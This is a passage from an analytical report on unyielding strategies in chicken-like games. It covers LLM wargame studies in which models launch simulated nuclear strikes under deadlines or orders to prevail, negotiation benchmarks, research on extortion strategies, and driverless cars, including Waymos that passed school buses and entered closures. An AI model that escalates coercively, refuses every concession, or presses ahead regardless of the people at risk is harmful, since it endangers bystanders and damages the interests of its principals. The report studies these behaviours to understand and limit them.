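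The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, some of them about national survival, so the deadline may not be what changed GPT-5.2's behaviour, as Payne acknowledges. The closest thing to a control is a scenario about mineral deposits. In one such game, which evidently ran without the usual 15-turn limit, Payne quotes GPT-5.2 still trying to avoid nuclear use on turn 40. With the limit in force, it launched a tactical strike on turn 15 and won. These are single games against different opponents, but they suggest that the deadline itself mattered.

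In the second game, GPT-5.2 reasoned that it was behind on the last turn and would certainly lose without using nuclear weapons. In terms of chicken, the deadline had greatly increased the penalty for yielding. If Hutter's payoffs were changed so that a driver who yielded to an opponent going straight would lose 30 points, as many as in a crash, a perfectly flexible driver would have no reason to yield, because going straight would never score lower than swerving.

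Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards answers people prefer. On this view, the training keeps the model from acting aggressively unless the pressure is high enough. He notes that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this.

### How much comes from the briefing

The scenarios put heavy pressure on the models not to yield. In one, three allies have said they will reconsider their security commitments if the leader backs down. In the first-strike scenario, the side that hesitates "faces total annihilation". A model that accepts these statements as true could refuse to concede even if it isn't generally stubborn.

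The briefing also described one leader as cautious but anxious to project strength, and the other as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures. Gemini often presented its unpredictability as a strategic asset, which Payne treats as part of the model's own style. But Claude produced much the same statements when it played the unpredictable leader.

Payne replies to such objections that every model played both leaders and that the models behaved very differently under the same briefings. This is good evidence that the models differ from one another, but it doesn't show how any of them would behave without the pressure that the scenarios put on both sides.

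League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, varied the game itself. Their AI players led two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. When the players set their own agendas, they avoided war but carried out nuclear demonstrations. When one side received new tactical nuclear weapons, they avoided both war and demonstrations. The players used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told the side with the new weapons to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

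They therefore suggest that escalation depends on the objectives in the game rather than on the models' dispositions. They contrast this with an explanation by Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who blame training text that contains far more about coercion and deterrence than about de-escalation. The two explanations are compatible, since an objective could lead a model to use strategies it learned from such text.

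League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't decide between the explanations. Their game also differed from Payne's because players described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. Still, comparing their second and third versions suggests that an instruction to prevail was enough to turn cautious players into aggressive ones. Most deployed negotiating agents receive this kind of instruction.

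Payne's sample is small too. Each pair of models played only six games, and the scenarios and deadlines varied between them. Two of the models were also below the top tier. Claude Sonnet 4 was nine months old when the study appeared, and Gemini 3 Flash belongs to Google's cheaper line. The results are weak evidence of how often a newer or larger model would escalate.

### Chicken without a story

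*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 standard games, including chicken and a version of chicken with a larger penalty for crashing. The prompts described no crisis and gave the models no leader or other character to play. They explained the payoffs in words and labelled the moves with neutral letters such as J and F. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played against one another and against fixed strategies. The other nine, all frontier models, played only against fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination.

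Of the 25 models, 20 went straight in fewer than 9% of rounds. Affonso thinks this may reflect training that penalises extreme outputs. The figure combines the two versions of chicken, so it doesn't show whether models went straight less often when the crash was worse.

The models' caution was specific to games like chicken. In prisoner's dilemmas and other tests of cooperation, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and 17 of the 25 models cooperated less than half the time. At least 12 of those 17 must be among the 20 that rarely went straight in chicken, so a model's readiness to defect is a poor guide to whether it will yield. The difference between the games makes sense because defecting is always the better move in a single prisoner's dilemma, while going straight in chicken is better only if the other player swerves.

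Models that nearly always swerve would make risky training partners. Under Hutter's payoffs, an agent that practised against them would learn to go straight, as in the earlier example where nine in ten opponents swerve. With the scoring that gives 1 point for winning, −1 for yielding and −100 for a crash, the result depends on how often the opponent goes straight. If it does so 9% of the time, swerving averages −0.09 points and going straight averages −8.09. Going straight is better only if the opponent goes straight less than 1% of the time.

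### Holding out over a price

A failed deal between two language models is hard to interpret because either side may have been unreasonable. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with TERMS-Bench, a test in which the agent negotiates with a program. The program has a private price limit, a level of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. It follows rules that the evaluator knows but the agent doesn't. In some negotiations the program bargains hard, and in others no price would suit both sides, so the agent should refuse.

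Thirteen language-model agents each played the same 1,800 negotiations. An agent could make an offer, accept or reject, but it couldn't withdraw a concession. When a deal was possible, the frontier models reached one at close to the maximum rate, so they didn't generally hold out until the talks failed. They differed in how much of the available gain they kept.

The deal rate alone can't identify a stubborn agent. Zhang and colleagues therefore split an agent's overall share of the gain into two factors:

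overall share = deal rate × share of the gain per deal.

Suppose one agent closes 90% of possible deals and keeps half the gain from each, while another closes 50% and keeps 90%. Both end up with 45% of the total possible gain, but the second is much closer to never yielding. A principal who loses money whenever talks fail would be far better off with the first. The benchmark gives both sides zero for a failed negotiation, so it doesn't penalise that loss.

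Zhang and colleagues also compared the agents with simple programs that concede at a fixed rate of 1%, 10% or 30%. The 1% program is close to a never-yield policy, so testers can compare a language model with it to see whether the model concedes more.

The test can also help explain why an agent holds out. In one condition, the agent must work out the counterpart's limit from its prices and messages, while in another the evaluator reveals the counterpart's limit, urgency and stance. An agent that holds out in the first condition but settles in the second had misjudged its counterpart. Better information won't help if an agent keeps demanding a price it knows the counterpart can't accept.

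### Do the same models hold firm in both?

Some results suggest that refusing to back down in a crisis and refusing to compromise on price don't go together in language models, but the games, prompts and model versions differ too much for a direct comparison.

In one of Affonso's games, two players each claim a share of 100 tokens, and both get nothing if their claims add up to more than 100. Anthropic's models claimed 32% to 41% of the tokens, although Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier Anthropic model, had won all its open-ended crises against other models by escalating. Across all developers, claims against other models averaged between 32% and 51%, regardless of how cooperative a model was elsewhere. A model can evidently be uncooperative in a prisoner's dilemma without making large demands in a negotiation.

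Gemini 3 Flash took part in both studies, although Payne used a preview version. In Affonso's cooperation games, it cooperated 84% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 0.3% of the time after its opponent defected, so it seems to follow a conditional rule. In the nuclear crises, where opponents were usually aggressive, an agent following such a rule could easily look as if it would never yield. Testing it against an opponent that backs down first would help distinguish a conditional rule from a refusal ever to yield.

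Behaviour changed in both kinds of test as the end approached. In Affonso's ten-round cooperation games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in round nine and never in round ten. GPT-4.1's cooperation rate fell from 47% to 1.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 hardly changed and cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. So a known last round affects some models much more than others, and a tester who stops early could miss this effect.

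### What role-play can show about a deployed agent

Role-play can show that a released model, without special training, will refuse every concession under some instructions. This matters because a company could write similar instructions by accident. For example, when prompting a sales agent, it might state that losing the customer would be a disaster, that the agent's manager despises weakness, and that the offer expires tonight. The agent would then be in much the same position as the leaders in Payne's study.

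The test can't show how often this would happen in deployment. A model that plays a Cold War leader may be writing what it expects such a character to do, and its answers put no one at risk. The same model might be more careful with a real contract, or less careful if its instructions don't mention the consequences of a failed deal.

Results for one version may not apply to the next either. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini. If a company upgraded from one to the other, its system could negotiate very differently under the same instructions.

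The most informative test would use the agent's actual instructions and change one thing at a time, such as the objective, the deadline, the penalty for failing to agree or the opponent's willingness to concede. An agent that compromises with ten rounds left, for example, may still refuse in the last one, when the other side has no time to respond. The test should also include a concession that is clearly better than no deal, so that refusing it is a mistake and not a sensible response to the scoring.

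## Whether an unyielding strategy holds up against other players

Under Hutter's payoffs, a never-yield policy can earn between −30 and 40 points a round, depending on how the other player responds. The table covers five kinds of opponent. The result for the last kind depends on the assumption that staying away is worth 10 points to each side.

| Opponent | Never-yield policy earns | Opponent earns |
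|---|---|---|
| Adapts, and swerves once it expects the agent to go straight | 40 | 0 |
| Also never yields | −30 | −30 |
| Committed to going straight before the agent moved | −30 | −30 |
| Punishes by going straight with probability r | 40 − 70r | −30r |
| Can refuse to play | 10 | 10 |

An agent that never yields will crash into an opponent that committed earlier, just as it would into one that simply never yields, even though the commitment gave it a warning and it could have swerved for a payoff of 0. LOLA did swerve after such a warning, when M-FOS chose its opening policy, although two LOLA learners crashed in most rounds. An opponent that knew the agent would ignore the warning would have no reason to commit, so these crashes are most likely when neither developer knows how the other's agent behaves.

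An opponent that can refuse to play will do so if staying away is worth more than the 0 points it gets for yielding. For example, a customer facing a stubborn sales agent can buy elsewhere. But the option to change partners can also help the stubborn side if power is unequal. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* reports a treatment in which partners could be replaced and 13 of the 29 players in the stronger position behaved extortionately. They earned 27.1 cents on average, compared with 22.1 for the other 16, and their partners earned 16.1 cents instead of 22.1.

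### Refusing with a chosen probability

If a company's agent is known to swerve for any driver who will certainly go straight, rivals have every reason to deploy agents that visibly never swerve. The company's agent could instead go straight with probability r whenever it faces such a rival. The rival then earns

40(1 − r) − 30r = 40 − 70r.

This is less than the 30 points from mutual swerving if r is above 1/7, or about 14%. At that rate, the agent that refuses loses 30r, or a little over 4 points a round.

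The threshold is below the break-even share of 1/4 because the refusals depend on the rival's policy. A rival that becomes willing to swerve gets 30 points every time, whereas the break-even calculation included opponents who go straight whatever the agent does.

A naive learner might not account for this. If the refusals depend on its past play, its choice in the current round can't change the chance of meeting one in that round. Unless it takes later rounds into account, it therefore learns to swerve only if r is above the usual 1/4.

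Refusing to yield is worthwhile if enough unyielding rivals respond by switching to mutual swerving. Each rival that switches raises the agent's score from 0 to 30, while each one that doesn't lowers it by 30r, where r is the agent's refusal rate. When r is 1/7, the agent breaks even if one unyielding rival in eight switches.

The same method works for dividing a sum. Suppose a negotiator considers an even split of 100 points fair and the other side demands 60. If the negotiator accepts with a probability just below 5/6, the other side expects slightly less than 50 and gains nothing by asking for more. Under this rule, small disagreements about what is fair rarely prevent a deal. A demand for 52 would fail only about 4% of the time, compared with about 29% for a demand for 70.

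Large differences between two players' ideas of fairness are a problem. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems, A and B, use different formulas for fairness. B believes it should get 67 units, and A believes B should get 50. A would refuse B's demand a quarter of the time, even though B isn't trying to bully anyone. If A changes its idea of fairness after failed deals, B can shift it by holding out. If neither side changes, they keep losing deals. In a contract with many terms, the two ideas of fairness could be so far apart that refusing some of the time does nearly as much damage as never giving in.

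Refusing to yield also causes real crashes. Under the scoring that deducts 100 points for a crash, an opponent that never yields earns an average of 1 − 101r against an agent that refuses with probability r. Refusing just over 1% of the time is therefore enough to make never yielding worse for the opponent than mutual swerving. But each refusal leaves the agent 99 points worse off than yielding would, and few principals would accept even a 1% chance of a physical collision.

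Refusal works less well against an opponent that loses little in a crash. If the opponent still got 20 points after a crash, the refusal rate r would have to be above 1/2, and if it got 30 or more, no refusal rate would be high enough. A single customer who walks away from a large retailer is in much the same position, because the retailer loses little from one missed sale.

Finally, an agent with fixed parameters won't respond when opponents refuse to yield. Its developer might respond after seeing its average score fall, but the average will fall noticeably only if many opponents refuse. Someone who meets the agent only once takes the full loss from refusing, while any benefit goes to those who meet its replacement.

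### Extortion and the strategies that make it backfire

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson described a subtler way to take the larger share in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their extortion strategies cooperate often enough to make cooperation the other player's best reply, but less often than the other player does. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics*, express the result as

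s_X − P = χ(s_Y − P).

Here s_X is the extortioner's average payoff, s_Y is the other player's, and P is what each gets when neither cooperates. The extortion factor χ is greater than 1. If χ is 3, the extortioner gets three points above P for every point above P that the other player gets, so the other player can raise its own payoff only by raising the extortioner's three times as much.

In chicken, never yielding is an extortion strategy. Suppose an agent always goes straight and its opponent swerves with probability y. Under Hutter's payoffs, the agent gets 70y − 30 and the opponent gets 30y − 30. Compared with the crash payoff of −30, the agent gains 70y and the opponent gains 30y, so the agent's gain is always 7/3 times the opponent's. The opponent's best reply is to swerve every time. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the best reply to a player who always defects is to defect,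 so an extortioner has to cooperate some of the time.

Chen and Fu study fixed strategies they call unbending. Against an unbending player, an extortioner's payoff falls as its extortion factor rises. An extortioner that adjusts the factor to maximise its payoff therefore brings it close to 1 and ends up playing tit-for-tat, copying the other player's last move.

One of their examples can be worked through for a game in which a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 3. The unbending player always cooperates after both players cooperated, two-thirds of the time after only it cooperated, never after only it defected, and a quarter of the time after both defected. These probabilities lead to the following average payoffs.

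| Extortion factor | Extortioner's payoff | Unbending player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (fair) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 1.36 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 1.32 | 0.26 |
| Never cooperates | 1.29 | −0.43 |

The extortioner always earns more than the unbending player, but it loses 28% of its own payoff when it raises its extortion factor from 1 to 2. A learner that compares its payoffs at different factors will therefore become fair.

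However, a learner that begins by never cooperating may get stuck. In this example, raising its probability of cooperating after the other player has cooperated lowers its payoff until that probability exceeds 1/5, so a learner that adjusts it in small steps could go back to never cooperating. An ingrained never-yield policy might be similarly hard to change.

Unbending players can also protect others from extortion. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) uses a mathematical model of players on a grid. When all the other players always cooperate, extortioners with a high enough extortion factor come to make up half the population. If the population also includes unbending players, extortioners can't dominate it, however high their extortion factor.

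An unbending player can steer an extortioner only if the extortioner keeps adjusting its strategy. If the extortioner's strategy is fixed and the other player learns to maximise its own payoff, that player learns to give in.

### People against extortionate programs

People don't always give in, even when doing so would earn them more. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 biology students each play 60 rounds against one of four fixed programs, two extortionate and two generous. Both kinds rewarded cooperation, but the generous programs weren't designed to earn more than the student. The students didn't know how long the game would last or whether their opponent was a person.

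The more extortionate program cooperated 69% of the time after both players had cooperated, 54% of the time after only the student had cooperated, and never after the student had defected. It would therefore have cooperated in about 64% of rounds with a student who always cooperated. Defecting would have cost the student money in the long run.

The table gives average earnings per round. The students' figures come from their total earnings, without the €10 they received for taking part.

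| Program | Program's earnings | Student's earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly extortionate | €0.192 | about €0.13 |
| Mildly extortionate | €0.208 | Less than the program |
| Mildly generous | €0.235 | More than the program |
| Strongly generous | €0.237 | about €0.28 |

Both extortionate programs beat their opponents, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than they did. Students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against the extortionate programs and 67.7% against the generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortionate program never cooperated, compared with one student in 30 facing a generous one.

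Hilbe and colleagues regard students' reduced cooperation with an extortionate program as punishment. Cooperating 10% less with the strongly extortionate program cost a student about €0.011 a round and the program €0.029, or 2.6 times as much. In Hutter's version of chicken, going straight instead of swerving against a never-yielder lowers the punisher's score by 30 points and the never-yielder's by 70, a similar ratio of 2.3. But people who will give up a few cents to punish unfairness might not risk a serious crash.

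The students may also have had too little time to learn that cooperating would earn them more. Hilbe and colleagues doubt that this was the main reason, because the generous programs were equally complex and offered similar incentives. More than half the students said that equality had influenced their decisions. Across all four programs, students cooperated 81.1% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22.0% after it had defected.

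*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) reports experiments showing that extortion can be profitable, a different result from that of Hilbe and colleagues. Someone who knows that the opponent is a fixed program also has less reason to punish it, since it can't learn from the punishment.

D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people who tried to extort one another succeeded only in games where extortion was part of an equilibrium. In other games, their attempts caused cooperation to break down. In chicken, one player going straight while the other swerves is an equilibrium, so extortion may work better there than in the prisoner's dilemma that Hilbe and colleagues used.

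A reward for beating the opponent can also make extortion worthwhile. In the experiment reported in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, people who played extortionately earned less from the game itself than generous players and came out ahead only because of a €10 bonus. Their partners punished them by defecting, but the extortionate players didn't become more cooperative. A developer who rewards an agent for finishing ahead of its opponent gives it a similar bonus.

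The people an agent represents may also want it to be stubborn. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, participants elected representatives who left other groups to cover their own group's shortfall toward a shared target.

### Programs that try bullying and then stop

*Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) compared 25 algorithms across the full range of two-player, two-action games, including chicken. One of them, Bully, presses for an outcome that favours itself and leaves its partner to adapt. The table gives Bully's rank among the 25.

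| Length of game | Rank by average payoff | Rank by worst-case payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 100 rounds | 3 | 7 |
| 1,000 rounds | 2 | 13 |
| 50,000 rounds | 1 | 20 |

In longer games, Bully's average rank improved but its worst-case rank worsened. The average probably improved because many partners eventually learn to give in, and a longer game gives Bully more time to profit from this. Against a partner that never gives in, a longer game only adds to Bully's losses, while more flexible algorithms have time to find a better response.

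The best algorithm overall, S++, chooses among a set of ready-made strategies and drops those that seem unlikely to earn as much as it expects. Crandall and colleagues ran 50 trials of chicken for each pairing. Against a copy of itself, S++ first tried to bully its partner, then switched to fair play when this failed. Against Bully, it learned to give in. It also taught another learning algorithm to accept the weaker role. S++ used its early rounds to test whether its partner would yield, so those rounds alone could make it look as if S++ never yields.

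The researchers then had 66 volunteers play chicken, a prisoner's dilemma and a turn-taking game, either with one another or with S#, a version of S++ that can exchange messages chosen from a fixed list. Without messages, pairs that included a person seldom cooperated. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, whether people played with each other or with S#. The main results combine the three games, so they don't show how often people yielded in chicken.

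S# sent more threats than people did, but the threats didn't prevent cooperation. Unlike many of the volunteers, it usually carried out the plans it proposed. The later study *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* notes that S# often fails to cooperate with people when it can't talk to them. A program that begins by bullying a person may therefore need a way to propose a fair arrangement afterwards.

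Trust may also affect whether an unyielding strategy succeeds. *Cognitive Model of Trust Dynamics Predicts Human Behavior* describes an experiment in which people played repeated chicken and prisoner's dilemmas against programmed partners. The model needed a trust mechanism to explain their behaviour across the 16 conditions.

### Fixed partners in Melting Pot

Melting Pot, a set of tests from Google DeepMind, shows whether agents can handle partners they didn't meet in training. In its chicken tests, described in *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), agents move around a map and collect red or green items. Red items make an agent more likely to play "hawk", or go straight, and green items make it more likely to play "dove", or swerve. Two agents play a round when one hits the other with a beam.

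Each player gets 3 points if both swerve and nothing if they crash. If only one swerves, that player gets 2 and the other gets 5. Two players who take turns going straight therefore average 3.5 points each, more than if both always swerved. Crashes also matter less than under Hutter's payoffs. If flexible agents swerve for each other, never yielding scores higher as long as fewer than half of all opponents never yield.

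The researchers trained agents together, then tested them without further training against bots with fixed strategies. These bots stick to their strategies more reliably than the supposedly unyielding seller in the tests by Liu and colleagues. The table applies the payoffs to 50 rounds against some of the bots, assuming that each player always plays hawk or always plays dove.

| Bot's strategy | Total for always going straight | Total for a better reply |
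|---|---|---|
| Always swerves | 250 | 250, by going straight |
| Always goes straight | 0 | 100, by swerving |
| Swerves until the agent goes straight once, then never again | 5 | 150, by swerving |
| Copies the agent's last move, starting with a swerve | 5 | 175, by taking turns |
| Goes straight until punished, then copies the agent's last move | 5 at most | About 170, by punishing once and then taking turns |

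Always going straight is a good reply only to the bot that always swerves. The last bot is a useful test because it changes its behavior only if the agent doesn't swerve at once, and the agent benefits from that change only if it is willing to swerve later. The best reply to this bot is to go straight first and then be willing to swerve.

In the game itself, each player starts a round with one item of each colour, so an agent that collects five red items still goes straight with a probability of only 6/7. This makes the real totals less extreme.

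Agapiou and colleagues plot their trained agents' chicken results as learning curves but don't list the scores. They report that most tests across all the Melting Pot games left plenty of room for improvement. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Dueñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) expected agents that favour going straight in an earlier version of chicken to do "exceptionally badly" against conditional cooperators. They also suggest that such an agent should look for partners it has seen collecting green items, so a stubborn agent can avoid many crashes if it can choose its opponents.

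*Beyond the high score* (2025) analyses results from a later Melting Pot contest. The contest scored entries by their agents' average return, scaled so that a score above 1 meant beating the best earlier baseline. But an average doesn't show how an agent behaves with each kind of partner. In the table above, an agent that always goes straight averages about 52 points per bot, but almost all of its points come from the bot that always swerves.

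### Losing and being exploitable

An agent loses if it scores less than its opponent, and it is exploitable if an opponent can profit at its expense by knowing its policy. A never-yield policy can't lose at chicken, because it either wins or ties in a crash. It also can't be exploited for points within the game, because an opponent can score at most 0 against it under Hutter's payoffs. Always swerving is exploitable, because an opponent that knows about it can go straight every time.

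An opponent with something to gain outside the game can still exploit a never-yield policy. A competitor that benefits when a company's deals fail could send the company's agent a counterpart that never agrees, and the agent would let every deal collapse. In a price negotiation, an agent that always holds out for the same figure may also ask for too little. If a buyer would pay $19,000 but knows that the seller's agent always asks for $16,000, the buyer saves $3,000 by accepting.

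Without such outside interests, the main danger for a never-yield policy is a low score. It does well if most opponents adapt to it, can't leave and rarely punish it. Under Hutter's payoffs, if nobody punishes it, it does worse than a flexible policy once 25% of all opponents never yield. If adaptable opponents punish it by going straight 10% of the time, that threshold falls to about 9%.

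## Machines in use that must decide when to yield

How well a never-yield policy works depends on the other road users, and no company can choose them. Few machines in use learned their behaviour by winning games of chicken, so they provide no direct evidence on whether such training makes an agent stubborn, but they do show why an operator might want a machine that yields less often, and who gets hurt or delayed when a machine misjudges when to yield.

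### Why a car that always gives way gets stuck

Drivers and pedestrians play a version of chicken at crossings without traffic lights. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Millard-Ball (2018) used the game to analyze how self-driving cars would change these encounters. He explains in Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* that pedestrians now usually yield, even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose in a collision and the driver might be drunk or distracted. A cautious self-driving car removes the doubt about the driver, so a pedestrian who leaves it enough room to brake can step out safely.

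Human drivers' unreliability therefore works like a commitment not to yield, although nobody intends it as one. Under the scoring that deducts 100 points for a crash, a pedestrian should wait if more than one driver in a hundred might fail to stop. If every driver could be relied on to stop, the pedestrian should always go first.

According to UC Santa Cruz, his university at the time, Millard-Ball thinks this could help make cities friendlier to pedestrians, but could also make self-driving cars so slow in town that fewer people adopt them. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* points out that his argument depends on pedestrians knowing which cars drive themselves, since those who can't tell still have reason to wait.

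### A car that sometimes keeps going

One remedy is a car that nearly always yields in the end, but not so predictably that people can count on it. The survey *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020) describes a model of this kind, sequential chicken, by Fox and colleagues. Camara and colleagues fitted the model to laboratory experiments with pedestrians.

In sequential chicken, a car and a pedestrian approach the point where their paths cross. At each turn, both choose at the same moment whether to move one step or two. Whoever passes first saves time, and the model expresses the cost of a collision in seconds of delay. If the car is y steps from the crossing point and the pedestrian is x steps from it, the value of their position is the equilibrium value of a two-by-two game with these four outcomes:

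v(y − 1, x − 1), v(y − 1, x − 2), v(y − 2, x − 1), v(y − 2, x − 2).

A program solves the game by working backwards from the collision point. In the solution, each player's chance of slowing down on a given turn rises towards one half as the players get closer. At least one player will very likely have yielded by the end, but this is not certain.

In a single round, the longer the delay from a collision, the less often each player keeps going. Suppose a player who slows down loses 1 second whatever the other does, and a collision delays each player by C seconds. If the other player keeps going with probability q, a player who keeps going loses Cq seconds on average. The two choices are equal when q is 1/C, so each player keeps going 1% of the time if a collision delays them by 100 seconds, and a third of the time if it delays them by 3.

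In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tested the full model on a small self-driving vehicle, with the penalty for a collision set at 100 seconds. Each of 27 volunteers crossed the vehicle's path 20 times. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and the volunteers had to take small steps that slowed them by a similar proportion. The researchers recorded 572 moments at which the two were on course to collide. The pedestrian eventually won 57% of these contests.

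The volunteers yielded more often as they got closer, much as the model predicts. But the collision penalty that best fitted their behaviour was only 3 seconds, far too low for a real road accident. Soni and Fox suggest that people were partly avoiding uncomfortable closeness to the vehicle. The fit also depends on the assumption that both sides used the same penalty, although the vehicle was using 100 seconds. And the volunteers knew that a person on board could stop the vehicle at any time. The experiment shows that people will sometimes wait for a machine that doesn't always yield, but a car maker can't use it to decide how often a car should keep going on a real street.

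### Punishing bullies on a one-lane bridge

A car can also avoid risking a collision and still discourage people from exploiting it. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, using an online game in which a person and a virtual self-driving car meet at a one-lane bridge. The car that starts closer has the right of way. Participants earned 13 cents a round, minus 1 cent for every two seconds they took.

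The researchers calculated what they call a Stackelberg punishment, the policy that earns the car the most while holding the person's expected earnings at or below a chosen cap. The calculation assumes the person makes the best reply to the car's policy. In a simplified version of the game, the best policy without a cap was to cross first every time, whoever had the right of way. An operator that cared only about its own score and could commit its car to a policy in advance would therefore choose never to yield.

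Cooper and colleagues instead set the cap at 2 cents and used the punishment only after bad behaviour. Their car obeyed the right of way until a person forced it to back off. In the next round, it drove onto the bridge and blocked the person for 18 seconds. In the simplified game, the person gets about 12 cents for going first and about 10 for going second behind a prompt car. Forcing the car to back off therefore gains the person about 2 cents in one round and costs them at least 8 in the next.

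A control group of 18 people faced a car that always backed off. Sixteen of them bullied it at least once, and all 16 did so again. Of the 37 people who faced the punishing car, 31 bullied it at least once, but only 17 of those did so again. The people who faced the punishing car were also more likely to call their own driving fair (73% compared with 32%).

The punishing car also honked, so the study can't separate the effects of the horn and the delay. The researchers found that without honking, people didn't understand why the car behaved as it did.

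The participants met the same car 20 times in a row, and it kept track of what they did, whereas a driver in a city may never meet the same car twice. A fleet could share its records, but blocking a bridge on a real road would also delay everyone behind the offender.

### Waymo's more assertive cars

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has tried to make its cars less cautious. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, Bindley (2025) quotes Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, as saying that the company wants them to be "confidently assertive". He said this was "really necessary" for expanding in San Francisco because its streets are so busy, and that cars that are too passive become disruptive. For example, the cars now cross a double yellow line to get round a stopped delivery truck.

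A pedestrian told Bindley that a Waymo began accelerating as soon as he had passed its front. Another Waymo set off from a four-way stop alongside the car next to it, without waiting for its turn. Ludwick wouldn't comment on specific incidents, but said Waymo designs its cars to respect the rules of the road. Bindley's article doesn't explain how the company changed the software. It is good evidence of what an operator wants, but not of whether rewards for winning would produce the same driving.

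Public collision figures don't show that the change made the cars more dangerous. When Bindley's article appeared, Waymo reported 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, but that the crash rate per million miles is falling. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymos were involved in 536 of the 572 self-driving-car crashes that California recorded in 2026 up to 19 November, but that count doesn't account for mileage or fault. None of these figures compares the cars before and after the change, so the crash rate might have fallen faster without it.

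Regulators have documented driverless cars that failed to give way. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes Waymos that stopped for a school bus and then set off while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo, Topka (2025) asked whether the company would stop operating while pupils were travelling to and from school, as the school district had requested after 19 incidents.

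Waymo updated the software, but according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 because most of the incidents had happened after the company reported the fix complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo from the state's freeways. The department cited two cases, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Three Waymos had entered an active construction closure, and another had tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. Similar problems in May had already led to corrective measures.

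These records don't establish that greater assertiveness caused the failures. The DMV wants Waymo to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. A car that doesn't recognise a closure isn't playing chicken with the workers behind it, but the result for them may be much the same because the car keeps driving toward them.

An operator can't make its cars safe for everyone else simply by making them more timid, because cars also cause trouble by stopping when they should go. FOX 11's *Rogue Waymo causing traffic jams in Culver City* reports that Waymos repeatedly got stuck while turning right at one junction in March 2026, for unknown reasons. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that driverless cars stopped at dead traffic lights and in the middle of junctions during a 2025 power cut in San Francisco.

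### Agents that buy and sell for people

*Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial with real goods that the AI company Anthropic ran in its San Francisco office. Its Claude models interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then traded on their behalf on Slack. Each agent had $100 to spend. Nobody could intervene once trading began, and the employees later exchanged the goods in person.

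In the version of the market that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. They had listed more than 500 items, so roughly a third sold. Some unsold items may never have attracted an offer, so this share isn't comparable to the deal rates in the earlier negotiation experiments. Anthropic doesn't report how many negotiations broke down, so the trial can't show whether firm agents lost deals that softer ones would have made.

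Anthropic ran three more versions of the market for comparison. In two of the four, it randomly gave some employees a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Some employees had also asked their agents to bargain aggressively. The table compares the estimated effects of the stronger model and of aggressive instructions.

| Outcome | Stronger model | Aggressive instructions |
|---|---|---|
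| Chance that a listed item sells | 7 percentage points higher, not statistically significant | 5 points higher, not significant |
| Price received by a seller | $2.68 higher | About $1 higher, not significant |
| Price paid by a buyer | $2.45 lower | $0.56 higher, not significant |

The average price was about $20, so the stronger model's advantage was substantial. The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. Participants rated each model's deals about 4 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 is fair to both sides.

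Aggressive instructions made no measurable difference in Anthropic's office market once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave them. In League and Dawson's simulated nuclear crises, by contrast, telling cautious players to prevail made them aggressive. Agents in the office market had less reason to fight, because the other side was a colleague's agent and a buyer who disliked one offer could look for something else. The trial also had only 69 people, so it could have missed a modest effect. Anthropic cites work by Imas, Lee and Misra in which people's prompts did affect how well their agents performed.

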